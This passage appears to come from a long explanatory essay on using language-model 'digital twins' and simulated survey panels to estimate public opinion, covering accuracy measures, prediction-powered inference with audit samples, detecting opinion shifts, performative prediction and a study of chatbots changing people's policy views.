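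Small changes can also add up. Suppose support for the road charge rises by 4 points on the first day of discussion, 2 on the second and about 1 on the third. If the daily rise keeps halving, support will rise by only about 1 more point in total. But if the daily rises follow the pattern 4, 4/2, 4/3, 4/4 and so on, support will rise by another 13 points between the third day and the hundredth. The two patterns differ by only a third of a point on the third day, which no ordinary survey could detect.

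Benjamin and colleagues found that the median student's inconsistencies fell from 6 to 2 during the first session, rose partway back before the second, and ended at 1. They conclude that eight rounds of reconsideration, four in each session, were not enough for choices to settle.

A student can resolve a conflict between two choices by changing either one, so students can become consistent without approaching any particular answer. The researchers therefore also checked whether students made the same choices in both sessions. Their first answers in each session matched 68.1% of the time, and their final answers matched 72.2%. Most students faced different sums of money the second time, which could justify some different answers. Among those who faced the same sums, first answers matched 72.5% of the time and final answers 77.7%. We would expect this if reflection moved people towards settled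 preferences, but more than a fifth of this group's final answers still changed within a few weeks.

The third poll that Goyal and colleagues analysed had no control group, but it assigned 617 participants at random to 116 small groups and recorded their discussions. A language model rated each statement as opposing a proposal, neutral or supporting it. In groups whose average statement was halfway between neutral and supportive, support for the proposal rose by about 0.8 points more on a 10-point scale than in groups whose average statement was neutral. The link was somewhat weaker, but still clear, among people who had said nothing about the proposal themselves. The briefing may have changed people's minds before they spoke, so the discussions may not have caused the shifts. Still, the link suggests that the route may matter, and that Ruth's considered judgment could depend on which group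 she was assigned to.

A city could test for such effects directly by randomly assigning half of its participants to study the asthma figures before meeting the shopkeepers and the other half to do the reverse, then surveying everyone each evening. With 400 people in each half, the difference between the halves would have a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. If a 15-point gap on the first evening had nearly vanished by the third, the order of the arguments would probably have little lasting effect on the total.

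Apart from sampling error, two random halves of the same group should have the same share of reflective verdicts in favour (R), if a single R exists. If their results were still 15 points apart at the end, at least one would be 7.5 points or more from R, which would give the city a minimum for the remaining error that it can't measure directly. Agreement between the halves would set no such limit, because both could have stopped at the same wrong answer.

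## Digital twins of survey respondents and how many people must still be asked

People sometimes change their answers when asked the same question twice, so researchers who build digital twins of real people compare a twin's accuracy with how often people repeat their own answers (test-retest consistency). The largest projects predict the views people state without being briefed or discussing the questions, so even a twin that predicted those views perfectly could be a poor guide to anyone's reflective judgment. The projects are still useful because they measure errors for each person, and those errors determine how many real answers a model can replace.

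### How researchers build a twin

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built digital twins of 1,052 American adults from interviews. An AI voice interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours, following an existing script that runs from childhood to current political issues and generating follow-up questions. Transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

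To make a twin, the researchers put one participant's interview transcript, survey answers or both into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. They withheld the answer to the question being predicted and dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview script. Even so, the interviews contained the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten.

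The latest version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5, and its figures differ from the 2024 version's widely quoted result that twins were 85% as accurate as people's own second answers. The table shows the newer results for the General Social Survey. The last column gives each accuracy divided by participants' own consistency.

| What the prediction used | Accuracy | Accuracy ÷ 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
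| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person's answer two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Several of the researchers have since founded or invested in companies that sell simulations of people, though they designed the study and collected the data before those companies existed.

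In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) used questionnaires instead of interviews. They asked 2,058 Americans roughly 500 questions over three rounds, on topics such as personality, reasoning ability and attitudes to money. The digital twins received most of these answers as text and had to predict the rest, which came from 16 experiments on biases in judgment and a study of which products people would buy at which prices. A fourth round repeated the experiments and the pricing study with the same people.

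Both methods take hours of each participant's time. Building twins from material that people have already produced would take much less, but *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) found that giving several older models a person's social-media posts did not consistently improve the models' predictions of that person's answers to a personality test.

### What dividing by consistency does to a score

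Toubia and colleagues scored a yes/no prediction as right or wrong. For a numerical answer, the score was

1 − |prediction − answer| / (range of the scale).

If a twin answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the person answered 5, the score is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. The twins averaged 71.7%. People's second answers, scored against their first in the same way, averaged 81.7%. People usually quote the ratio of the two, which Toubia and colleagues report as 87.7%. To calculate it, the researchers had to ask everyone twice, once to learn what the twin should have predicted and once to measure how consistent people are.

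The ratio makes weak predictions look good. Random guessing scored 59.2%, which becomes 72% when divided by people's own consistency of 81.7%. The twins closed 56% of the gap between guessing and people's own consistency, which is a more informative measure. In the study by Park and colleagues, giving everyone the most common answer scores 75% after the same kind of division, and the best prompted twins closed about two-thirds of the gap between that score and 100%.

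A divided score can also exceed 100%, because, as with the kidney questions, two answers from the same person conflict more often than either departs from that person's usual answer. If each answer departs from the usual one 12% of the time, two answers agree about 79% of the time. A model that always predicted each person's usual answer would match 88% of first answers, so its divided score would be 88/79, or 111%. A twin that scores 92% may therefore have room to improve by more than 8 points.

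Consistency also has little to do with being well informed. If Ruth wrongly believed on both occasions that the road charge applied to night shifts, her answers would be consistent, and a twin that copied her mistake would get a perfect score.

The reverse also happens, because twins score lower when they fail to copy people's mistakes. In one task, where the best strategy is always to bet on the likelier outcome, every twin in Twin-2K-500 did so but only about 30% of people did. Toubia and colleagues ask whether twins should count as "improved" humans. If so, some of their errors in predicting people's stated views would bring them closer to people's reflective judgments. That is quite plausible for the betting task, since most people would probably accept the better strategy once it was explained.

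Other errors are harder to interpret this way. About 45% of participants refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried a 5% chance of death but prevented a flu with a 10% chance of death, while only 4% of twins refused it. People might accept the vaccine on reflection. But the twins also judged a doctor's risky decision favourably whether or not the operation succeeded, so their answers may instead reflect more trust in doctors than people have. About 45% of participants supported more deportations, while 74% of twins opposed them. That question has no arithmetically correct answer, and the twins' answers alone can't show whether the difference comes from better reasoning or from the model's political leanings. To find out, someone would have to give real people the arguments and ask them again.

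### What the personal data adds

Toubia and Gui also worked on a much harder test of their own twins. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. They gave the model different amounts of information about each person. The table shows its average accuracy and the average correlation between predictions and answers across people.

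| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random guessing, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

More than two hours of questions raised accuracy by 0.002 over demographics alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The gain is small partly because the accuracy score rewards safe guesses. If half of a group answers 3 on a seven-point scale and the other half answers 5, predicting 4 for everyone scores 83% without distinguishing the two halves. Correlation measures whether people who give higher answers have twins that do too. The personal data did improve the correlation, but only to 0.197, which is still weak.

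In other projects, twins have matched their people more closely. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 Germans from an existing household survey. On 183 held-out questions, their best versions reached an accuracy of 78.8% and a correlation of 0.59. In the study by Park and colleagues, twins with interview and survey data agreed with their own person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation given no information about the person 64% of the time. Twins with only demographics resembled the generic simulation more than their own person, agreeing with the simulation 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time.

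Newer models may explain part of the difference, but probably not most of it. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, ran several other models, some of them recent, on the original Twin-2K-500 tasks. Accuracy stayed between 67.8% and 72.0%, and most correlations for individual questions were below 0.30. The kind of question seems to matter more. The German survey covers subjects such as work, family and household equipment, where you can often infer one answer from another, while Peng and colleagues asked people to react to unfamiliar situations. Park and colleagues had a similar difficulty with their economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins based on interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average, while predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28.

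A new road charge probably falls somewhere in between. Ruth's answers about cars and taxes contain some information about her view of it, but nobody has asked her about this scheme.

### Correcting the predictions with an audit sample

A city can combine its digital twins' predictions about many people with real answers from a few, using a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. The real answers come from an audit sample of people chosen at random and asked directly. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) explains the method at length.

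Suppose the city has twins of all 100,000 adult residents, and the twins predict that 58% favour the road charge. The city then asks 1,000 residents chosen at random. The twins had predicted 57% support among these 1,000, but 49% say yes. The twins therefore overestimated support in this sample by 57 − 49 = 8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the whole city is 58 − 8 = 50%.

In symbols, let f be the twin's prediction for a resident and Y the resident's real answer, with N residents in total and n in the audit sample. The estimate is

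(1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (Y − f).

The first sum runs over everyone and the second over the audit sample. Because the city chose the sample at random, the average prediction in the sample is expected to equal the average prediction in the city. The two cancel, leaving the average of Y. Bad predictions make the estimate less precise, but even terrible twins don't bias it.

How the city surveys the audit sample determines what it estimates. If it phones them, it estimates their stated views. If it first invites them to a weekend of briefing and discussion, Y is their considered judgment. The correction then removes the model's average measurable error, M − D, apart from sampling error, even though the twins learned only from stated views. It does not change the unmeasurable remainder, D − R.

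The same estimate can be written another way:

49 + (58 − 57) = 50.

The estimate now starts with the people's own answers and adds a small adjustment from the twins. The twins predict slightly more support in the city than in the sample, which suggests that the sample happened to include a few too many opponents. This adjustment should count for more when the twins are better at distinguishing supporters from opponents, so *PPI++* (2023) multiplies it by a weight, λ, from 0 to 1. A weight of 0 ignores the twins, and a weight of 1 gives the original method.

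The best weight follows from a short calculation. Write σ_Y for the standard deviation of the answers, σ_f for that of the predictions, and r for the correlation between them. When predictions are plentiful, the variance of the estimate is

(σ_Y² − 2λrσ_Yσ_f + λ²σ_f²) / n.

This is smallest when λ = rσ_Y/σ_f, and then it equals σ_Y²(1 − r²)/n. A survey with no twins has a variance of σ_Y²/n, so n answers combined with twins are as informative as

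n / (1 − r²)

answers without them. For a question on which the city is evenly split, 1,000 answers give the following results.

| Correlation r | 1,000 answers are worth | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| 0.2 | 1,042 | 3.0 points |
| 0.5 | 1,333 | 2.7 points |
| 0.7 | 1,961 | 2.2 points |
| 0.9 | 5,263 | 1.4 points |

At the average correlation that Peng and colleagues found, digital twins of everyone in the city would save the city about 40 phone calls. At the German correlation of 0.59, 1,000 answers combined with twins would be as informative as about 1,530 answers without them.

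Using the wrong weight can be worse than having no twins. If r is 0.2 and the predictions vary 70% as much as the answers, the best weight is about 0.29. A weight of 1 raises the variance by 21%, so the 1,000 answers give only as much precision as 826 would without twins. The city also has to estimate the best weight from the audit sample, so very small audits gain little. Song and colleagues cite a result for normally distributed data in which predictions help only if r exceeds 1/√(n − 2). That threshold is 0.03 for 1,000 answers and 0.19 for 30.

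People's inconsistency also limits the saving. On survey questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between people's first and second answers. If the remaining variation is random noise, even perfect predictions of everyone's settled view would have a correlation of only √0.76, or about 0.87, with a single answer. In that case, 1,000 answers would be worth at most roughly 4,200, however good the model.

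With no audit sample, the city has no errors to average, so it can't compute the correction. The estimate stays at 58%, and the city can't tell that it is 8 points too high, even with another million predictions. It also can't calculate r, which requires pairs of predictions and answers.

Audits on earlier questions still provide some guidance. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, the twins' average answer missed the human average by about 0.35 standard deviations, which they calculate is about as good as asking 10 people chosen at random. In the study by Park and colleagues, the twins with interviews and surveys missed by 0.16 standard deviations. By the same rough calculation, that is about as good as asking 40 people. A city with no time to ask anyone might reasonably accept that accuracy if the new question resembles the earlier ones, though the accuracy is known only because someone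 audited the twins on those earlier questions.

### How much asking the twins replace

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that a model's high accuracy doesn't justify skipping the correction. They describe a simulation in which a model's predictions were correct 90% of the time, but using them directly in a regression biased the result by roughly 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when the errors are related to whatever the researcher is studying, for example if a model's predictions are slightly too high for one party's voters and slightly too low for the other's.

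With the correction in place, the savings have mostly been modest. In one experiment that Hullman and colleagues discuss, researchers combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones, which together were worth at most 11,275 human decisions. Two large social surveys gained up to 14%. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether researchers who have enough human answers to measure a model's bias reliably would do just as well using those answers alone. When the correlation between predicted and human answers is 0.2, they nearly always would.

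Better predictions can add more precision. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) reports that in one setting, adding a model's predictions improved precision as much as recruiting nearly 50% more participants. By the formula above, a gain of that size requires a correlation of almost 0.6.

In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used 12 experiments, in which people saw one of two versions of a scenario, to test how much the Twin-2K-500 twins could help estimate the difference in answers between versions. They first subtracted the average answer for each version, since people's and twins' answers would otherwise correlate merely because both react to the wording. The median correlation was then 0.028. The highest was 0.26, at which the twins help about as much as surveying 7% more people.

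Some of the twins with almost no correlation looked very good by the usual standard. When the wording described the same options as gains or as losses, people's average answer shifted by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94, yet the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.003. Both can be true because randomly shuffling the twins' answers among everyone who saw the same version would leave the averages unchanged but remove any link between an answer and the person it was supposed to represent. Twins without that link could not show whether an audit sample happened to contain too many people of one kind, and predictions make an audit more precise only by showing this.

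Even researchers who want only averages need to know which of the twins' averages are right. In the same set of experiments, the effect of money already spent on later choices was −0.62 for people and +0.91 for twins, and an arbitrary starting number shifted people's estimates by 0.93 but the twins' by only 0.12. Researchers could tell which of the twins' results to believe only by comparing them with the human data.

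Wang and colleagues also considered a study that had recruited 90% of its planned participants. Twins can make up the shortfall only if 0.9/(1 − r²) is at least 1, which requires an r of at least 0.32. None of the 12 experiments reached that value, and the twins never made up the missing 10% in 500 random trials of each experiment at the size of the real study.

These twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, which is now an old model. The researchers therefore tried six models on how Democrats and Republicans think the other side sees them, a question that should suit twins better because a person's party is obviously relevant. The best average correlation was 0.22, for GPT-5.4, and the largest possible reduction in variance was 6.9%. In each of three model families, the newer model came closer to the human averages. The correlation rose in two of the families and fell slightly in the third. Better models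 may well help, but closer averages are weak evidence that they have become better at telling people apart.

The calculation assumed that the city already had its twins, so it left out the cost of making them. Park and colleagues paid participants $60 each for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. Suppose the city makes twins of 10,000 residents at that price, which comes to $600,000, and that an ordinary survey answer costs $5. With 1,000 audit answers per question and a correlation of 0.7, the twins save about 800 answers, or $4,000, per question and recover their cost after about 150 questions. With a correlation of 0.2, recovering the cost takes more than 3,000 questions, and residents' views would have to stay much the same throughout.

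### Whom to ask

A random audit questions many people whose answers the model already predicts confidently, which can seem wasteful. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) describes a hypothetical personal AI with information about its owner's politics that might one day vote on hundreds of ballot questions for them. The proxy would consult its owner only when it could not confidently determine their position from their past votes and conversations.

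This is a sensible way to avoid bothering people, but it is a poor test of the proxy's accuracy. Suppose the model's predictions have high confidence for 80,000 of the city's residents and low confidence for the other 20,000.

| Group | Residents | Predicted in favour | Really in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model confident | 80,000 | 60% | 50% |
| Model unsure | 20,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 58% | 50% |

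If the city asks 1,000 of the unsure group, it will find about 50% in favour, as predicted, and conclude that the model is working well, so the estimate will stay at 58%. A random audit of 1,000 people would include about 800 from the confident group and reveal an average error of about 8 points. Ruth might be among those 800. The model gives a 95% probability that she will say no, because its data show that she drives to work and has opposed every previous charge on drivers, but she has since read that the scheme exempts night shifts.

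This can happen even when the model's confidence is roughly accurate. In the confident group, it could be right about 90% of people, as its confidence implied, but its errors about the other 10% could all lean the same way. The plan to have an extrapolated volition refer its uncertain questions to humanity has the same weakness, as would any check that lets the model choose when it is checked.

Song and colleagues state the general condition that every kind of person must have some real chance of being in the audit sample. The chances can differ, as long as the city knows them and gives more weight to people who were less likely to be asked. The city can therefore concentrate on doubtful cases while still checking some confident ones. Suppose the model is wrong about 10% of the confident group and 40% of the unsure group, with errors equally common in both directions. The most efficient audit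 then asks two people from the confident group for every one from the unsure group, instead of the four to one that random sampling would give. With this design, 1,000 answers give about the same precision as 1,110 from a simple random audit. The gain is small because most people are in the confident group, so even a low error rate there produces many errors in total.

The AI Frontiers essay also suggests the beginnings of a better check. A proxy could guess its owner's answer to a new question and then ask whether the guess was right, so that both would learn how far to trust it. To catch confident mistakes, the proxy would have to check a random sample of its guesses. If Ruth's proxy casts 400 votes a year and checks one in twenty, she answers 20 questions. Even if all 20 guesses are right, the proxy could still be wrong up to 14% of the time, at 95% confidence, so Ruth might want more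 checks on subjects she cares about. But if all 100,000 residents did the same, the city would have two million checks and could measure even a small average error on almost any issue.

Even when people are invited at random, those who answer may differ from those who don't. If the city calls 5,000 people and the 1,000 who pick up are angrier about the charge than the rest, the corrected estimate will overstate how angry people are overall. Twins can help where willingness to answer depends on something in the data, such as age. Song and colleagues show that the corrected estimate and an ordinary survey are both biased when willingness depends on the opinion itself.

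Developers can also spoil an audit by training the model on the answers used to check it. A model trained on the 1,000 answers will predict those 1,000 people extremely well, which makes its remaining error look smaller than it is. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping. Developers can use one set of answers for both purposes by training on some and checking on the others in turn, but no answer can check a model already trained on it. To audit the improved model, the city needs people whose answers weren't used to train it.

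## Opinions that change after the model is built

A model that passes a careful audit can still become inaccurate, because people change their minds while the data behind the model stay the same. In the clearest early example, a chatbot had to predict American opinion about a war that began after its training data ended.

### A war the chatbot had not read about

In *Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling*, Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier (2023) had the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT answer seven questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, an online survey of about 60,000 Americans. Each prompt described a person's age, gender, race and political ideology, and asked for a numerical position and a short letter to the editor. The 56,000 simulated answers cost about $18. On some questions, the average simulated answers across five ideological groups correlated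 strongly with the survey's, at 0.97 for the Supreme Court and 0.98 for banning abortion.

The model's training data ran to September 2021, and Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The survey that autumn included a question on whether the United States should stay out of the conflict. Support for involvement was widespread and differed little between liberals and conservatives. The simulated respondents were much less supportive and more divided, and the very liberal ones opposed involvement. One simulated young liberal wrote that America should not act as the world's police force and should spend the money on health care and education.

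Sanders and colleagues think the model was extrapolating from the left's opposition to earlier wars, such as the invasion of Iraq. The question mentioned Russia's 2022 invasion, which gave the model some context, but it had no information about the reports of possible war crimes or a Democratic president's strong support for Ukraine. Its prediction was sensible for 2021, so a reader could not have told from the letters that it was wrong.

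This was only one question, and timing may not explain the whole error. The model also underestimated support for gun background checks and for producing more fossil fuel, two issues Americans had debated for years. The survey seems to have offered the Ukraine statement as a box to tick, and the researchers counted an unticked box as strong disagreement, which may exaggerate how united people were. Sanders and colleagues note that a poll a few months later might have found a growing split among conservatives, so a model retrained on that autumn's answers could soon have been out of date too.

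### Whether newer models keep up

Two of the same researchers have since tried another method. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) asked a newer model what percentage of a group would choose each answer, instead of having it play one person at a time. This was more accurate in 1,299 of 1,680 comparisons. But the model's training data ran to October 2023, after the release of the 2022 survey they tested it on, so the result doesn't show how well the method would predict opinions from after the training data ends.

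A more direct test is to ask a model how people answered the same question in two different years. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) did this with 10,360 pairs of survey results from 72 countries. In France, for example, 46.5% of people in 2010 agreed that we worry too much about the environment and not enough about prices and jobs, but by 2020 only 17.4% did. Six models predicted the answers for both years, and the researchers kept, for each model, the three-quarters of questions on which it seemed best informed.

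Where opinion had noticeably changed between two years, a model's predictions for both years were closer to the real answers from the same one of those years in 80–87% of pairs. Each prediction was closer to the answers from its own year in only 9–15%. The models predicted the direction of large changes fairly well but underestimated their size. On questions about democracy, models were accurate for both years in 71% of pairs where opinion had been stable and in 17% where it had shifted strongly. All the surveys date from 2022 or earlier, so the models' training data could have covered many of the changes they missed.

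When the prompt named no year, the most recent survey was the closest match in only 46–48% of cases. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared models with three waves of one of the same surveys and found that the models matched contemporary opinion best. The two findings are compatible, because the latest wave can be the best match on average without being the best match for most questions.

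Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, had seven models simulate surveys of computer-security staff from 2017 to 2025. The models' answers matched the real ones no less closely for years after their training ended than for years before. However, agreement was low throughout, so the models had little accuracy to lose, and changing the year in the prompt barely changed their answers. The respondents were also professionals describing their workplaces, and the models could not search the web.

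When a model's predictions differ from the results of an old survey, the survey may be out of date. In Korea, the share of people using generative AI rose from 13.7% in 2024 to 31.6% in 2025. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) reports that one simulated panel overestimated the 2024 figure by 26 points and the 2025 figure by 7. This example concerns behaviour rather than opinion, and the study could not determine why the panel was closer to the 2025 figure.

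Many opinions change slowly. In about a quarter of the pairs that Saha and colleagues collected, the answers had hardly changed between the two surveys. An old model could still predict those answers as well as it ever did, but it is difficult to know which questions have such stable answers.

Sanders and colleagues suggested that access to the web might help. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared five polls with predictions that nine versions of language models, some with web search, made almost daily during the 2024 American election. All nine overestimated how many people viewed Kamala Harris favourably, typically predicting about 60%, roughly 10 to 15 points above the polls. Errors about Donald Trump were smaller and went in both directions. Models with web search changed their answers more often than models without it, but were not consistently closer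 to the polls.

The models are now old, and the comparison was slightly unfair. They were asked how voters would answer an exit poll after the election, while the polls surveyed adults or registered voters months or weeks before it. Current models may well search better. But a model that finds a recent poll and repeats its result still relies on someone having asked people, and there may be no poll about a new road charge in Ruth's city.

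A city could instead rerun its model every month and watch for changes in the predictions, but predictions can change even when people's opinions haven't. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot configurations to rate the same policies twice a day for 30 days. The ratings were mostly steady, but three changes in the companies' services shifted them with little or no sign in the interface. In one case, two versions of Claude gave markedly more neutral ratings on five days in the week before Anthropic released a new model. These were the chatbots' own judgments, but a similar change could just as easily affect predictions of public opinion.

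A simulated panel's answers can also change between surveys, even when the model stays the same. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found that common ways of making simulated people more varied mainly made their answers more random. With one model, such a panel's answers changed roughly twice as much between two surveys as real people's did over ten days.

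### Two cities with the same data

A population's opinion can change because people's circumstances change. Suppose a new tram line leads half the drivers in Ruth's city to sell their cars. If non-drivers are keener on the road charge, support will rise, and the city can predict this just by giving the model its updated vehicle records. Opinion can also change because the same people, with the same cars and jobs, start to judge the charge differently. Their records stay the same, so the model's prediction does too.

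The next table compares two possible versions of the city a year after the model was built. The numbers are invented.

| Group | Share of residents | Model's prediction | In favour if nobody changed their mind | In favour if opinion fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 60% | 50% | 50% | 35% |
| Non-drivers | 40% | 75% | 75% | 60% |
| Everyone | 100% | 60% | 60% | 45% |

In the first city the model is exactly right, and in the second it is 15 points too high and has the wrong side winning. Now imagine a test that uses everything the model knows about residents and raises an alarm if opinion seems to have changed. Call this information X. Since X follows the same pattern in both cities,

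P(alarm in the second city) = P(alarm in the first city).

If the designers allow a false alarm 5% of the time in the first city, the test will catch the change only 5% of the time in the second. Averaged over the two cities, it is right half the time, which is no better than chance. More residents or a better-designed test won't help, and neither will the model's own confidence, because the model computes that from X as well.

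In machine learning terms, the tram line changes P(X), the mix of people, while a change of mind changes P(Y | X), the judgments Y of people with given characteristics X. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) makes essentially the argument above and demonstrates that none of its indirect warning measures moved at all when only P(Y | X) changed. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), which is about ranking shares, proves that under the same condition no combination of scores meant to forecast a model's errors does better than chance.

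Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose we know everything about the old population, including its answers, and everything about the new one except its answers. We can work out how accurate an arbitrary model is on the new population only if we also assume enough about the change to determine how people with each set of characteristics now judge. Knowing that would also be enough to replace the model with the best possible one.

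Two common assumptions can lead to very different conclusions from the same data. Suppose that 60% of residents supported the charge last year, and that half of the supporters and a fifth of the opponents followed the city's clean-air campaign online. That means 38% of residents followed the campaign last year, and suppose 33.5% follow it this year.

The first assumption is that people with the same characteristics judge as they did before, which researchers call covariate shift. Last year 79% of followers and 48% of everyone else supported the charge. Applying those rates to this year's numbers gives

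0.335 × 79% + 0.665 × 48% ≈ 59%.

The second assumption, label shift, is that supporters and opponents each follow the campaign at the same rate as before. If s is the share in favour, then

0.5s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.335,

which gives s = 45%. So support has either barely moved or collapsed, depending on whether following the campaign shapes people's opinions or merely reflects them. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that no single method can be right under both assumptions. The city could find out which one held by asking residents.

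These results don't rule out methods that work much of the time, and Garg and colleagues offer one. They choose a confidence level so that the share of old cases below it equals the model's known error rate, then estimate the new error rate as the share of new cases below that level. This was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods on a range of image and language tasks, but it would report no change in the error rate in the second city.

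Other detectors rely on judgments usually changing at the same time as the data. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) identifies this assumption behind methods that use no new answers, and *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) counts mixed changes, in which both happen at once, among those that such methods can detect. The assumption is often reasonable. The invasion of Ukraine changed what Americans read and wrote about long before the survey, and a program that monitored the news would have detected the change. Pollsters could have learned from it that this was a good time to ask about Ukraine, but not that very liberal Americans would favour getting involved.

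### How many people it takes to notice

The good news is that detecting a change by asking people is not very expensive. Suppose the model says that 60% of residents favour the charge, and the city wants to notice if the true figure has fallen to 55%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching the fall. With p₀ = 0.60 and p₁ = 0.55, the number of people it has to ask is

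n = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]² ≈ 760.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The number of people needed depends far more on the size of the fall than on the size of the population, which doesn't appear in the formula. About 760 people chosen at random are enough for a city of 100,000 or a country of 300 million, provided they answer.

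| True support now | Random respondents needed |
|---|---|
| 59% | 18,900 |
| 58% | 4,700 |
| 55% | 760 |
| 50% | 190 |
| 45% | 85 |

The last row shows the change from the first city to the second. Data on every resident would not be enough to distinguish the two cities, but 85 random answers would be enough four times out of five.

These figures are for testing the model's 60% as a fixed number. To find out whether opinion itself has changed since last year's survey, the city needs about 1,530 people in each survey, because both have sampling error. It can save money by returning to the same people, which removes much of the random difference between two samples. If the correlation between people's first and second answers is 0.7, asking about 460 people twice is enough. But those people will not include anyone who has moved to the city since the first survey, and being interviewed may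 have made them think more about the charge than their neighbours have. A good set of digital twins could also reduce the number of people needed, as in an ordinary audit sample.

A city needs to survey more people if it wants to detect changes within groups or limit false alarms from repeated checks. The chatbot underestimated overall support for involvement in Ukraine and also misjudged how support differed between ideological groups. An average for the whole population can hide errors in those differences. Checking five ideological groups separately for a 5-point fall takes 760 people in each, or 3,800 in all. A city that tests every quarter for five years, at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if opinion never changes. Testing at the 1% level reduces this to 18%, but raises the number of people needed each time from 760 to about 1,130.

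Tracking considered judgments instead of stated views adds the most cost, because the city then has to brief each new sample and give people time to discuss the issue. A panel of 471 people, the size of the one that discussed the Shin-Kori reactors, would reliably detect only a fall of about 6 points or more.

Whether a change in stated views counts against the original prediction depends on why the views changed. If support fell from 60% to 45% because of a false rumour that the charge applies to ambulances, residents' reflective verdicts may not have changed, in which case a model that had predicted them correctly would still be right. If support fell because the pilot scheme failed to reduce traffic, the original prediction may have rested on a factual mistake. A survey can measure the fall, but the city also has to ask people for their reasons and check the facts behind them.

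### When the model changes the opinions

The model may also change people's opinions itself, since they may hear its predictions or ask it for advice. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave the name "performative prediction" to cases in which a model's predictions affect the outcome being predicted. For example, a traffic forecast that sends drivers to a quiet road can make that road busy.

Suppose half of Ruth's city would support the charge if nobody published a prediction. When the city publishes one, some people follow what they take to be the majority, and support becomes 30 + M/2, where M is the predicted percentage. If the model predicts 70%, support will be 65%. The developers survey people, find the 5-point error and retrain the model to predict 65%. Support then drops to 62.5%, so they retrain it again. The prediction and the survey result eventually both settle at 60%.

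Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable. They show that repeated retraining reaches one if people respond weakly enough to the model and the function that measures its errors meets certain mathematical conditions. In this example, each extra point in the prediction moves support by half a point, so the errors shrink with each retraining, but they would grow if it moved support by more than a point.

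With support at 60%, a random audit of the city would find no measurable error, even though support is 10 points higher than it would have been without the model. Continuing to ask people doesn't reveal the model's effect, because everyone the city asks has already heard the prediction.

Influence through conversation may be stronger, because a chatbot can give reasons. *DeliberationBench* measured this influence in a randomized experiment with 4,088 Americans, 65 policy proposals and six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The proposals came from four deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, clean energy, voting rules and the behaviour of chatbots. Participants rated several proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, chatted with a model and rated them again. Three-quarters discussed the topic, for about ten minutes on average, and the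 rest talked about travel.

About 44% of those who discussed the topic said the chatbot had changed their views. Their ratings of each proposal moved by an average of 0.94 points for the political questions and 1.30 for the questions about AI. The researchers compared the average shift on each proposal with the shift in the original deliberative poll. Proposals that had gained support through deliberation also tended to gain it through conversations with the models, for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and the AI questions (p = 0.01). There was no clear association among people who had talked about travel, but that group was only about a third as large, so a weak association would have been harder to detect.

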